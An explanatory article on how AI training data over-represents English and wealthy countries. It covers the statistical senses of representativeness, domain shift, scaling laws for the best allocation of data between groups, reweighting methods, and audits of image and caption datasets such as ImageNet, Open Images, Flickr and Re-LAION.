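# How well AI training data represents the world's population, and what happens when it does not

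## What it means for training data to represent the world's population

AI models learn from examples that people have written, photographed or recorded, and far more of those examples come from some countries, languages and groups than from others. For example, according to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025*, about 19% of the world's people speak English, yet English accounts for 45% of web addresses and 56% of the open datasets on Hugging Face, a leading site where developers share AI data and models.

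These percentages count different things. The 19% covers 1.5 billion English speakers, but only 390 million of them, about 5% of humanity, grew up with the language. The 45% comes from the July 2025 data of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers train on. Common Crawl assigns languages with an automatic detector that recognises 160 of the world's 7,000 or more languages, and its table counts only the main language of each page. The 56% is a share of datasets in April 2024, so a dataset of a few hundred sentences counts as much as one of a trillion words.

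Other ways of counting the same sources give similar numbers. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) measured bytes instead of datasets in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*. In December 2025, English made up 57% of the volume of language-labelled text on Hugging Face and 42% of Common Crawl pages. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test for language models, reports that English makes up 41% of a 2026 Common Crawl release and that the language detector probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts.

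Estimates for the web as a whole differ much more. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026. *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026), by OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, puts it at 20% of web pages, close to the share of people who speak it. If the lower estimate is right, English is hardly overrepresented on the web, and the excess arises in what crawlers collect. Either way, developers train on the archive rather than the web itself, and English's share of the archive is more than twice the share of people who speak it.

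### How a model learns from examples

A model is, roughly, a very large formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine its output. In training, a program gives the model an example, compares the output with the right answer, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and then repeats this with the next example. For an image classifier, an example might be a photograph with the label "stove". For a language model, it is a stretch of text, and the right answer is the next word. The World Bank compares a training set to a textbook, though a fact usually has to appear many times before a model learns it, while a student can learn it from a single line.

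Developers first pretrain a large model on broad data such as Common Crawl, then fine-tune it in much smaller rounds on chosen data, such as example answers written by paid annotators. *Why AI Is WEIRD and Should Not Be This Way* (Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model acquires its knowledge mainly in pretraining and that later rounds shape how it draws on that knowledge. A language missing from pretraining is therefore a different problem from one missing only from fine-tuning, where the model may handle the language well but lack examples of how to behave in it.

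The training distribution is the mix of people, places, languages and situations from which a model's examples come. The target population is the people and situations the model will be used on. Coverage means which groups appear in a dataset, and in what amount. Allocation is the share of the training set that comes from a given group. Mihalcea and colleagues imagine a seller of African bath sponges who searches the web for "sponge" and finds that one picture in a hundred looks like her goods. In a training set with that mix, her sponges would be covered, with an allocation of 1%.

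Group error is a model's error rate on one group. It can be very high even when the overall error rate is low. If a group makes up 1% of a model's users, and the model fails on every member of that group but on no one else, its overall error is 1% and its group error is 100%.

A low-resource language is one with little digital text or speech to train on, however many people speak it. Daniel Gerszon Mahler writes in the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026) that languages of poorer countries are underrepresented online even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), an analysis of 150 papers that mention the term "low-resource", found little agreement on which languages qualify, so two results about "low-resource languages" may concern languages in very different circumstances.

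### Four senses of "representative"

Statisticians argued over the word "representative" long before machine learning. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) traces the dispute to 1895, when the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer proposed studying a population through a part of it, an "approximate miniature", and some colleagues thought the idea dangerous. In 1979 and 1980, William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller published four papers on how people used the term. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) describes the six meanings Kruskal and Mosteller found: an unsupported claim of quality, the absence of selective forces, a miniature of the population, a typical or ideal case, coverage, and a placeholder for a sampling method that the writer specifies later.

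For training data, four senses do most of the work.

- **A random sample.** Every member of the population has a known chance of selection. The guarantee belongs to the procedure: such samples match the population on average, but any single draw can be lopsided. Web data does not qualify, since nobody draws web pages by lot from a list of the world's people.
- **A miniature.** Groups have the same proportions in the dataset as in the population. The match holds only for the traits someone chose to check, and Chasalow and Levy point out that a match on every trait at once is impossible. It also requires knowing the population. If nobody knows its distribution, as the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) observes, nobody can show that a sample represents it.
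- **Coverage of every group.** Each group appears, in whatever proportion. This is a weak demand. The language labels on Hugging Face name 7,934 languages, but Wilson and colleagues found that 96% of them occur only inside multilingual datasets, and typically in few of those.
- **Enough data on each group.** The model has sufficient examples to work for everyone it will serve. Chasalow and Levy cite Buolamwini and Raji's "user-representative sets", which hold equal amounts of data on each subgroup of users. Equal amounts are only a means to the end, though. How much is enough depends on the task and the model, and it takes testing to find out.

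A small invented dataset shows how these differ. Suppose that in some region 90% of people speak language A, 9% speak B and 1% speak C, and a developer gathers 100 voice recordings to build a speech recogniser. Suppose also, unrealistically, that 30 recordings of a language are enough.

| How the developer gathers the recordings | A / B / C | Random sample? | Miniature, by language? | Coverage? | Enough on each? |
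|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, with quotas matching the population | 90 / 9 / 1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Names drawn by lot (one possible draw) | 92 / 8 / 0 | Yes | Nearly | No | No |
| Volunteers, with equal quotas | 34 / 33 / 33 | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The dataset with matching quotas reproduces the region's language shares exactly, but it includes only one speaker of C. A survey statistician would prefer to draw names at random, but about 37% of such draws would include no speakers of C (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times). The equal split would badly misrepresent the region, but it would probably produce the recogniser that performs most evenly across languages.

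Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compared miniature and coverage samples using US Census Bureau records on 195,665 Californians. They trained a linear regression model to predict income from age, education, working hours, race and a few other traits. One training sample, the miniature, matched California's proportions by age, sex and race. Another, the coverage sample, favoured people who were unlike most others in the data. Each held about 31,000 people. When tested on Californians outside the training data, the model trained on the coverage sample had a squared error about 5% higher than the model trained on the miniature. When tested on the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, its error was lower in 41 of the 50 places, by 4% on average.

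The coverage sample also narrowed the gap between White Californians and Native American Californians, who make up 0.9% of the records, on two measures of fairness. Both test whether predictions depend on a person's group, one of them with true income held fixed. Neither is an error rate, so the experiment doesn't show whether predictions for Native Americans became more accurate. It does show that the better sample depends on where the model will be used, since the miniature did better where the data came from and the coverage sample did better in most other places.

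A dataset can therefore be representative only of a particular population. In *What does it mean to be "representative"?*, a paper about medical research, Rudolph, Zhong and colleagues (2022) call a study representative if its estimate carries over to a stated target population. Losing sight of that target can lead to serious errors. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* wrongly predicted the result of the US presidential election. Its target population was voters, but Matthew Salganik's textbook *Bit by Bit* recounts that its list of 10 million names came mostly from telephone directories and car registrations, which favored wealthier people during the Depression.

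Web data has a similar coverage problem, because it includes only people who publish online or whom others publish about. In *Q2 2026 Update*, Skrenta (2026) states that Common Crawl aims for a dataset "representative of the open web". Even a dataset that fully met this aim would leave out most of what people offline know and say, and Mihalcea and colleagues put those with limited or no internet access at 37% of humanity in 2024. Developers commonly test a model on a held-back part of its dataset, but this won't reveal the omission. Chasalow and Levy note that the held-back part represents only the original dataset. A group missing from the dataset will therefore be missing from the test too.

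### How data differ from place to place

Domain shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Its types are defined in terms of the input, *x*, and the correct answer, *y*. The model is trained to estimate *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability of *y* given *x*.

**Inputs can look different across places even when the correct label is the same.** A stove in Norway is probably an electric hob, while one in Burundi may be a charcoal burner or three stones around a fire, but the correct label for each is "stove". This is called covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs, *p*(*x*), changes while the probability of a label given an input, *p*(*y* | *x*), does not. *GeoNet* (2023), a collection of photographs for testing image models across geographies, also separates changes in the object itself ("design shift") from changes in its surroundings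 ("context shift").

**The right answer to the same input can differ from place to place.** A thumbs-up means approval in one country and is an insult in another. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of soft drinks, whose everyday name varies across the United States. In these cases *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability of an answer given the input, changes. Researchers call this concept shift, and *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks it as the hardest kind of shift for any system that learns from examples. Adding data from both places does not solve the problem by itself, because the model gets conflicting answers to the same input unless something in the input reveals the place.

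**The frequency of answers differs between places.** Malaria is common in Burundi and very rare in Norway. Suppose 90% of people with malaria have a fever, as do 5% of everyone else. If one person in a thousand has malaria, a patient with a fever has about a 2% chance of having it. If one in ten has malaria, the chance is 67%. The disease causes the same symptoms in both places, so *p*(*x* | *y*) is constant and only *p*(*y*) differs. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls this prior probability shift. A developer who knows the local frequencies can often correct for it without collecting new examples. But places rarely differ only in frequencies, and *GeoNet* still found gaps after accounting for them.

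**The language differs.** This is the most extreme form of covariate shift, because the inputs in training and in use may hardly overlap. The difference can also be between dialects of one language, which makes it easier to miss. Mihalcea and colleagues imagine a Canadian school whose AI tutor misunderstands pupils writing in the local French dialect. Measuring how much of the training data is "French" would not reveal that problem.

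Much of the research on representation uses a simpler picture, which *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists as sub-population shift. The world consists of groups, each with its own distribution *p*ᵢ. The training data mixes them with weights αᵢ, and the target population mixes the same groups with weights βᵢ:

training: Σ αᵢ *p*ᵢ(*x*, *y*)  use: Σ βᵢ *p*ᵢ(*x*, *y*)

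The αᵢ are the allocations. A miniature has αᵢ = βᵢ for every group, and coverage fails for any group where αᵢ is zero and βᵢ is not. If *e*ᵢ is the error on group *i*, the overall error in use is Σ βᵢ*e*ᵢ, so a small group's error barely affects the total. This framework assumes that a group's training examples resemble its members in use, which is false when, say, only the young and urban speakers of a language write online.

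### When is missing data the cause?

Suppose the speech recogniser makes more mistakes on language C. The obvious explanation is too few recordings of C, which *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) calls representation bias. The development data under-represent some of the people who will use the model, and the model then fails to generalise to them. The framework also lists other faults that could produce the same result. Under measurement bias, the labels are poor stand-ins for the truth, as they would be if careless transcribers had worked on C. Under evaluation bias, the test or the scoring method is at fault. C might also be harder to transcribe, so that equal data would still give unequal errors.

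An audit of the dataset can show that C is scarce, and a test of the finished model can show that its group error is high, but together these findings establish only a correlation, not that the scarcity causes the error. Languages with little data also differ from English in script, in their speakers' wealth and in the quality of their online text, and any of these could contribute to the error. Firmer evidence comes from changing the amount of data on C, holding everything else fixed, retraining the model and measuring whether the group error changes. Almost no one outside the companies that build the largest models can run this experiment on them, because of cost and secrecy.

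## Theory: how a group's share of the data affects its error

A model's overall error is Σ γᵢ*e*ᵢ, the average of its group errors *e*ᵢ weighted by each group's share γᵢ of the target population (the βᵢ of the previous section). The average can therefore be low even when one group's error is high. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a network to tell blond hair from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, which they divided into four groups by hair colour and gender. The network was right on 94.8% of new photographs overall, but on only 41.1% of those in the worst group. Blond men, the smallest group, made up 0.9% of the training photographs.

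This identity holds for any model, however it was trained. Predicting how a group's error will change with its share of the training data requires a further assumption.

### A scaling law for groups

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, assume that group errors follow a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts error from the amount of data:

error on group *i* ≈ σᵢ² / *n*ᵢ^*p* + τᵢ² / *n*^*q* + δᵢ

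Here *n*ᵢ is the number of training examples from group *i*, and *n* is the total across all groups. The other symbols are constants that researchers estimate by training many models on different amounts of data.

- **σᵢ² / *n*ᵢ^*p* is the error that only the group's own data can reduce.** For a speech recogniser, it might come from words that occur in no other language. The exponent *p* sets how quickly it shrinks. If *p* is 1, doubling the group's data halves this part of the error. If *p* is 0.5, halving it takes four times the data, and if *p* is 0.2, it takes 32 times.
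- **τᵢ² / *n*^*q* is the error that anyone's data can reduce.** A recogniser can learn to ignore traffic noise from recordings in any language.
- **δᵢ is the error that no amount of data removes.** Some recordings are too muffled for anyone to make out.

Suppose a model predicts rents in two cities from the size of each flat. An extra square metre adds the same amount to the rent in both cities, but each city has a different base rent. Flats in either city help the model estimate the rent for an extra square metre, but only a city's own flats help it estimate that city's base rent. For a linear regression of this kind, Rolf and colleagues derive a squared error on city *i* of about *s*²(1 + 1/*n*ᵢ + *d*/*n*), where *s*² is the random variation in rents and *d* is the number of traits the model uses. This formula has all three parts of the scaling law, with both exponents equal to 1.

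The constant τᵢ is zero if a developer trains a separate model for each group, because other groups' data then have no effect. If group membership makes no difference to the task, σᵢ is zero and it doesn't matter whose data the developer collects.

### The best allocation

Suppose a developer can afford *n* examples and may choose how many come from each group. The split affects only the σᵢ² part of the formula, since *n* is fixed and δᵢ never changes. If *p* is the same for every group, Rolf and colleagues prove that the overall error is lowest when each group's allocation is proportional to

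(γᵢσᵢ²)^(1/(*p*+1))

At the best split, moving an example from one group to another no longer lowers the overall error. A group's best share of the data grows with its share of the population, but less than proportionally. The best split is the same whether the total *n* is ten thousand examples or ten million.

For example, a population might be 90% majority and 10% minority, with a budget of 10,000 examples. If *p* is 1, σ² is 100 for both groups, and the other terms are zero, each group's error is 100 divided by its number of examples. The best allocation is proportional to the square roots of the population shares, 0.9 and 0.1. These square roots are in the ratio 3 to 1, so the minority should get 25% of the examples.

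| Minority's allocation | Minority examples | Minority error | Majority error | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1.00 | 0.010 | 0.109 |
| 10% (matches the population) | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.011 | 0.020 |
| 25% (lowest overall error) | 2,500 | 0.04 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| 50% (equal) | 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

Even a developer who cares only about average error therefore does better by giving the minority more than its share of the population. With 10% of the data, the minority has so few examples that each new one reduces its error substantially. Replacing 100 majority examples with 100 minority ones lowers the minority's contribution to the overall error by about eight times as much as it raises the majority's.

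The equal split has the same overall error as the split that matches the population, but its minority error is only a fifth as large. The 25% split has the lowest overall error, but the minority's error is still three times the majority's. The equal split is the best choice here for a developer who wants the lowest possible error on the worst-off group.

These answers depend on the constants. The equal split would give the lowest overall error if the minority's σ² were 900 instead of 100, and matching the population would do so if it were about 11. A lower exponent also moves the best allocation closer to the population share. With *p* at 0.5 and equal σ², the minority should get about 19% of the data.

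A developer does not have to find the exact best allocation. In the example, the overall error stays below 0.018 for any minority allocation between 15% and 40%. Raising the allocation from 15% to 40% cuts the minority's own error from 0.067 to 0.025, so a developer can help the minority substantially with almost no increase in the overall error.

*Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar plateau with a different mathematical model, in which each group's features follow bell curves and every group counts equally in the test. In this model, a balanced training set gave 92.1% accuracy, and the best tenth of the mixes computed gave at least 91.8%. The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on 343 mixes of each of four datasets, and many unbalanced mixes matched or beat the balanced one. Their main experiments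 used only four groups, defined by two yes-or-no attributes, so the result may not carry over to a model that serves hundreds of languages.

### What happened on five datasets

To test their theory, Rolf and colleagues divided the examples in each of five datasets into two groups. They kept the size of each dataset's training set fixed and retrained the model as they varied one group's share from 0% to 100%. They repeated each setting ten times.

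| Dataset | What the model predicts | Groups | Training examples | Fitted *p* for each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-4 | Whether the subject of a small photograph moves by air or land | Animals / vehicles | 10,000 | 0.47 / 0.54 |
| ISIC | Whether a skin lesion is malignant | Patients 55 and over / under 55 | 4,092 | 0.20 / 0.13 |
| Goodreads | The star rating that goes with a book review | History / fantasy | 50,000 | 0.07 / 0.02 |
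| Mooc | Whether a student earns a certificate in an online course | Secondary schooling at most / more | 3,897 | 0.14 / 0.07 |
| Adult | Whether a person in 1994 US census data earns over $50,000 | Women / men | 10,771 | 0.02 / 0.21 |

On the two image datasets, the overall loss (a general term for measures of error) rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the CIFAR-4 training set, and when older patients made up less than 20% of ISIC's. The researchers had set animals at only 10% of the CIFAR-4 population, so neglecting even a small group can sharply raise the overall loss. On the other three datasets the overall loss changed less, though the best allocation always included some of each group. In the middle of the range of allocations, group losses often varied considerably while the overall loss hardly changed, similar to the worked example.

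Rolf and colleagues set the allocations themselves and drew the examples at random, so their results are good evidence that allocation itself affects group error. The results are weaker evidence for the particular scaling law, which the researchers fitted to 1,240 training runs per dataset, varying both the total amount of data and the split. The curves followed the general trends, but the estimated constants were unstable. For fantasy reviews, the estimate of σ was 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.69. For the less educated students in Mooc, the estimate of *p* rose from 0.14 to 1.0 when the researchers removed demographic information from the model's inputs.

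The fitted exponents are also far below the value of 1 used in the worked example. For younger patients in ISIC, the exponent is 0.13, so halving the part of the error that depends on the group's own data would take about 200 times as much data from them. The formula for the best allocation does not strictly apply, because the exponents differ between groups.

Rolf and colleagues used Goodreads reviews to test whether a developer could still use such a fit to plan data collection. They fitted the law to a pilot sample of 5,000 reviews, used it to choose the split with the lowest predicted loss on the worse-off genre, and then drew a new training set with that split. On average, this gave a lower loss on the worse-off genre than either an equal split or one that matched the population, and the overall loss was no higher. But for a new dataset of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share for one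 genre ranged from almost nothing to 82% across ten pilot samples. A developer can use a pilot to learn that one group needs much more data than another, but can't rely on it to set a precise quota for a dataset many times its size.

### Reweighting the data instead of collecting more

Collecting data is expensive, so developers often try to compensate during training for a group's small share of the data. The standard method, importance weighting, multiplies the loss on each example by γᵢ/αᵢ, its group's share of the population divided by that group's share of the training data. If a minority makes up 10% of the population and 1% of the data, each of its examples has a weight of 10.

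On average, the weighted loss equals the loss on the true population. But counting each of a hundred recordings ten times adds no new data, and it magnifies any oddities among them tenfold. Rolf and colleagues prove that, unless the weights are already at a particular optimum, some other combination of weights and allocation has the same average with less random variation. When a group's weight is above its optimum, lowering the weight and collecting more of that group's data reduces this variation.

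A more aggressive method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss, rather than the average loss over all examples as ordinary training does. It needs a group label on every training example, but not on the examples the model is applied to after training.

Both methods can fail with large neural networks, which can fit their training data perfectly. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, so changing the groups' weights makes little difference. In the hair-colour experiment, Sagawa and colleagues found that ordinary training and group DRO both reached near-perfect accuracy on every group's training photographs, but only 41.1% on new photographs from the worst-performing group. The networks had learned the rare training examples without learning a rule that worked for new photographs from the same group.

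The remedy was to stop the network from fitting its training data perfectly. When Sagawa and colleagues ended training early, switching from ordinary training to group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 25.0% to 88.3% and lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.8%. On a language task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the same switch raised worst-group accuracy from 66.0% to 77.7%.

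Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found a similar pattern for importance weighting. The weights affected networks early in training, but the effect faded with further training if the network could separate the training examples correctly. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), got the same result.

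Reweighting gave limited help in Rolf and colleagues' tests. On the two image datasets, group DRO reduced group losses more than importance weighting did. Both methods helped most when one group made up a tiny share of the training data, and their advantage shrank near the best allocation. On the other datasets, the researchers tested only importance weighting, which had little effect on Mooc and Adult and made the Goodreads model worse.

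Repeating a small group's examples is another way of weighting them. Pan and colleagues tried this on composite pictures of birds, where the background misleads the model because waterbirds usually appear over water. Repeating examples until the groups were equal barely changed worst-group accuracy, which went from 37.6% to 36.6%. Discarding examples from the larger groups instead raised it to 83.7%. The surplus examples had reinforced the misleading association with the background, so more data from other groups did not help here, as the scaling law assumes it always does.

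### When data from elsewhere cannot help

Rolf and colleagues found a similar problem in ISIC, which combines images from several studies. One study, SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images (44%). All of its lesions were benign, and many of its images contained coloured dots that made them easy to recognise. Removing SONIC from the training set raised the model's chance of ranking a random malignant lesion above a random benign one from 0.890 to 0.905 on the other studies.

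An earlier theory deals directly with whether data from one place can serve another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a model that learns from a source domain and then works in a target domain. For tasks with two possible answers, and leaving out an allowance for limited samples, they prove that

target error ≤ source error + ½*d* + λ

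The distance *d* measures how much the distribution of inputs differs between the two domains, counting only differences that models of the chosen type can detect. Researchers can approximate it without knowing any correct answers, by training a classifier to guess which domain an input came from. If the classifier does no better than chance, models of that type cannot tell the domains apart. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that a single model of the chosen type can achieve on both domains.

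The proof compares the trained model with the best shared model. On the target, the trained model can be wrong only where the shared model is wrong or where the two disagree. The rate at which they disagree can differ between source and target by at most ½*d*. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

A large λ means that no single model of that type does well in both places. Suppose a model must label gestures from two countries as friendly or rude. In each country, 20% of the gestures are a thumbs-up, which is friendly in the first country and rude in the second. The inputs are the same in both countries, so *d* is zero. But any model that gives a thumbs-up one fixed label mislabels it in one of the countries, so λ is at least 0.20. A model that learns the first country's gestures perfectly will mislabel 20% of the gestures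 in the second, however many examples from the first country the developer adds.

This follows from the definition of λ, not from the bound. The bound is only an upper limit, so the error can be low even when the bound is high. Since λ is the lowest combined error any model of that type can achieve, every such model's target error is at least λ minus its source error. If more source data pushes the source error close to zero, the target error must therefore be close to λ or higher. The value of λ can fall to zero only if the model is also given the country each gesture comes from and has examples from both countries.

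For stoves in Norway and Burundi, the problem is more likely to be a large *d*. One model could in principle recognise them all, so λ may be small. But a model trained only on Norwegian kitchens may never learn what the two kinds of stove have in common, and when *d* is large, the bound does not rule out a high error on stoves in Burundi.

Ben-David and colleagues also asked how to combine a few target examples with many from the source. Using values close to those of a real task, judging whether Amazon product reviews were positive, they calculated that a developer with more than about 3,130 target examples should ignore the source data, even if the supply were infinite. Beyond that point, the source data's differences from the target would add more error than the larger sample would remove. In their experiments with clothing reviews as the target, training on more distant product categories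 led to higher errors, and with enough clothing reviews it was best to use those alone.

The bound is much less useful for predicting an actual error rate. For reviews of books and DVDs, the distance term alone came to well over one half, so the bound could not rule out an error rate as high as guessing would give. λ is also hard to measure, because it depends on the correct answers in the target domain. A developer with enough of those answers to estimate λ could train on them instead.

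### What the formulas leave out for large pretrained models

The formulas assume that every example belongs to one known group, but web pages seldom record who wrote them, and a bilingual teenager in Lagos belongs to several groups. The formulas also assume that the labels are equally accurate for everyone. If transcribers make more mistakes in language C, the model will learn to reproduce those mistakes even with the optimal allocation.

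The evidence for the scaling law comes from training sets of at most tens of thousands of examples, and from models that do one task each. A language model pretrained on trillions of words does thousands of tasks, and a group's error differs from task to task. The fits do not show that the same exponents, or even the same kind of curve, would hold at that scale. The law also has no term for model size, so it cannot describe languages competing for a model's limited capacity.

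Pretraining also changes what *n*ᵢ means. The image models that Rolf and colleagues used had already learned from other photographs, so an allocation of zero did not mean that the model had never seen an animal. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) varied the mix of groups in the data used to fine-tune pretrained image and text models. When they tried to fit scaling laws like Rolf and colleagues', small changes in the data gave very different curves. Some groups gained nothing from a larger allocation. For example, a chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether its fine-tuning data contained none of them or only them. The researchers attribute the differences to how distinctly a pretrained model represents each group internally, which depends on the model as well as on the group's share of the data.

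## Audits of datasets: whose images and texts are collected and kept

Web pages and images seldom come with a record of who made them, so an audit has to estimate coverage and allocation from clues in each example, and the choice of clues affects the results.

### Assigning an example to a place

A phone or camera can record in a photograph's file the coordinates where it was taken. These are precise, but most photographs lack them. Naggita, LaChance and Xiang (2023), in *Flickr Africa*, searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for the name of each of 54 African countries. The share of results with coordinates ranged from 7% for Rwanda to 26% for Cape Verde. Users can also change or delete coordinates, and the software that converts them into a country name often fails near borders.

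The words attached to a photograph can be a much poorer guide to where it was taken. Only 5% of the results for "Chad" that had coordinates came from Chad, while 55% came from the United States, presumably because Chad is also a man's name. Of the results for "Guinea", 30% came from Papua New Guinea.

Common Crawl sorts its pages by country using the country codes at the end of web addresses, such as .ng for Nigeria. In early 2026, 29.7% of its pages had European addresses, 8.9% Asian, 3.0% South American and 0.6% African. But 45% ended in .com or .net, which anyone in any country can register. North America has only 1.6% by this count, about half of South America's share, because most American sites don't use .us. The shares can also change for reasons unrelated to how much people publish. British addresses fell from 1.75% of pages in 2022 to 0.77% in 2023, then rose to 2.09% in 2024. Brazilian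 and Australian addresses also dipped in 2023. A change in how the crawler chose pages is a more likely explanation than a one-year collapse in publishing in all three countries.

Captions often name places, but software can misidentify them. "Buffalo" may be a city or an animal, and "Cambridge" may be in England or Massachusetts. Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, tested several tools on Wikipedia sentences that mention cities in ten countries with small economies, such as Botswana, Tajikistan and Yemen. When a program looked up every word in a list of place names, 13% of the countries it assigned were right. A standard name-recognition tool found only 21% of the countries it should have found, compared with 57% on ordinary web captions. The comparison is rough because Wikipedia sentences differ from captions, but an audit using that tool could well have undercounted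 countries that were already scarce in the data.

Language is the easiest clue to whose text a dataset contains, since a detector can label almost any page, but it is a weak clue to country. A page in Spanish may come from any of about twenty countries, and a page that a Filipino writes in English is counted as English. Tagalog, the most widely spoken language of the Philippines, has about the same small share of Common Crawl as Khmer, the language of Cambodia, which has a much smaller population. *M-GATE* attributes this to the dominance of English on the Philippine internet.

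### Photographs: ImageNet, Open Images and Flickr

In 2017, many developers trained image classifiers on ImageNet or Open Images, two public collections of labelled photographs. In *No Classification without Representation* (2017), Shankar, Halpern and colleagues used web addresses and surrounding text to find the country of about 2 million of the 9 million photographs in Open Images. Of these, more than 32% came from the United States, and six countries in North America and Europe supplied 60%. India supplied 2% and China 1%, though more than a third of the world's people lived in those two countries. In ImageNet, where they could locate a smaller share of the photographs, about 45% came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China.

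Shankar and colleagues then asked workers in Hyderabad, India, to find online photographs of bridegrooms from their own communities. They ran these through two classifiers, one trained on each collection. Both gave the label "bridegroom" a much lower probability on the Hyderabad photographs than on the collections' own test photographs. The ImageNet classifier often labelled the Hyderabad photographs "chain mail", a kind of armour. On web photographs from other countries, the Open Images classifier gave "bridegroom" a high probability for bridegrooms in the United States and Australia but was inconsistent for those in Ethiopia and Pakistan.

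Shankar and colleagues did not retrain the classifiers on a different mix of images, so their comparison is a correlation and does not establish the obvious explanation, that the classifiers had seen few Indian weddings. In every case they examined, the part of the photograph that led to a wrong label such as "chain mail" was the face, not the clothes, which counts against the simplest version of that explanation.

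The photographs in Open Images, and some of those in ImageNet, came from Flickr, so Naggita and colleagues looked for geographic imbalance there. They compared four African countries with four European ones of similar population. Switzerland and Sierra Leone each have between 8 and 9 million people, but a search for Switzerland returned 129,518 photographs with coordinates, about 18 times as many as the 7,303 for Sierra Leone. Across Africa, countries with larger economies and more internet users tended to have more photographs. Having English as an official language made no measurable difference.

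The researchers also looked at who had taken the photographs, using random samples of 2,000 from each of the eight countries. According to the users' profiles, foreigners had taken about 2.7 times as many of the Sierra Leone photographs as locals had, and 4.4 times as many in Djibouti. In Switzerland, Finland and Cyprus, locals had taken more than foreigners. A profile shows only where a user claims to live, so a Sierra Leonean in London who photographs a visit home counts as a foreigner. Even so, a model trained on these photographs learns about Sierra Leone largely from pictures taken by visitors, and counting the images from each country would not reveal this.

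The photographs showed much the same things on both continents. About 90% had a public setting, so Flickr has few pictures of kitchens or bedrooms. If that rate held for all the photographs with coordinates, Switzerland would have about 13,000 in private settings and Sierra Leone about 700. A developer teaching a model what stoves look like in Sierra Leone would have to search among those 700. About 80% of the African photographs were also labeled "All Rights Reserved", which limits their legal use.

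### Billions of captioned images

Newer image models train on far larger collections, which pair images from the web with their captions. Basu and colleagues audited three of them: Re-LAION2B-en, DataComp1B and Conceptual Captions 12M. The first two come from Common Crawl, and the third from Google's own crawlers. The audit covered 20 common subjects, including houses, kitchens, cars, roads, beaches, wedding dresses and flags.

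1. For each subject, the researchers drew up to a million captions from each dataset that contained the word.
2. A large language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, picked out any place names in a caption.
3. A program looked up the closest matches in GeoNames, a database of the world's place names, and the language model used these to choose a country.
4. A classifier discarded images that did not show the subject, such as a caption about a house with a photograph of its owners.

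The researchers tested this method on 5,000 web captions they had labelled by hand. Of the countries it assigned, 91% were correct, and it found 93% of those it should have. It did about as well on captions about countries with small economies, at 95% and 91%, so it largely avoids the undercounting that older tools were prone to.

The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the images that the method could match to a country. Africa accounted for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. In Re-LAION2B-en, 15 countries accounted for 77.2%, and 12 of the top 15 were the same in all three datasets. A developer who adds a second English-caption dataset therefore gets more images, but mostly from the same countries.

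These shares are based only on captions that include a place name, and 55% to 58% of captions include none. Locations are missing most often from captions of domestic scenes. In Re-LAION2B-en, 83% of kitchen captions had no location, compared with 20% of flag captions. The images without a stated location may also come from a different mix of countries than the rest. Someone selling a house in Ohio has less reason to write "United States" under the picture than a tourist has to write "Kenya" under a picture of a beach. If that habit is common, the true American share is higher than the measured one.

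A country's number of images correlated strongly with the size of its economy (0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation). In Re-LAION2B-en, this correlation was 0.84, much stronger than the correlations with population (0.26), income per person (0.22) and the number of internet users (0.34). These correlations don't show why countries with larger economies have more images. Online shops, tourism, the number of websites and the use of English could all contribute.

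Some subjects need a measure other than population, since a landlocked country should have few images of beaches. For eight of the subjects, Basu and colleagues compared a country's share of the images with its share of the real thing, using figures such as the number of households, the length of the coastline and the size of the road network. They called a country underrepresented if its share of images was less than two-thirds of its real share, and overrepresented if it was more than one and a half times that share. On average, 33.8% of countries were underrepresented and 32.4% overrepresented. The United States was consistently overrepresented, while Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti were often underrepresented. The results varied widely by subject. For example, 56% of countries were underrepresented in images of mountains, but only 5% in images of islands.

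The mix of countries changed with the language of the captions. Basu and colleagues translated Spanish, Hindi, Greek and Japanese captions from the multilingual part of Re-LAION into English and applied the same method. The most common countries for each language were largely those where most people speak it. South America's share rose from 1.8% in English captions to 26.4% in Spanish ones, second only to Europe's 40.9%. Japan was the most common country in the Japanese captions. Translation errors may distort these figures somewhat, but the shift for South America is far too large for them to be the main cause. Much of the imbalance therefore arises when developers keep only English captions, which excludes images from these countries that are captioned in other languages.

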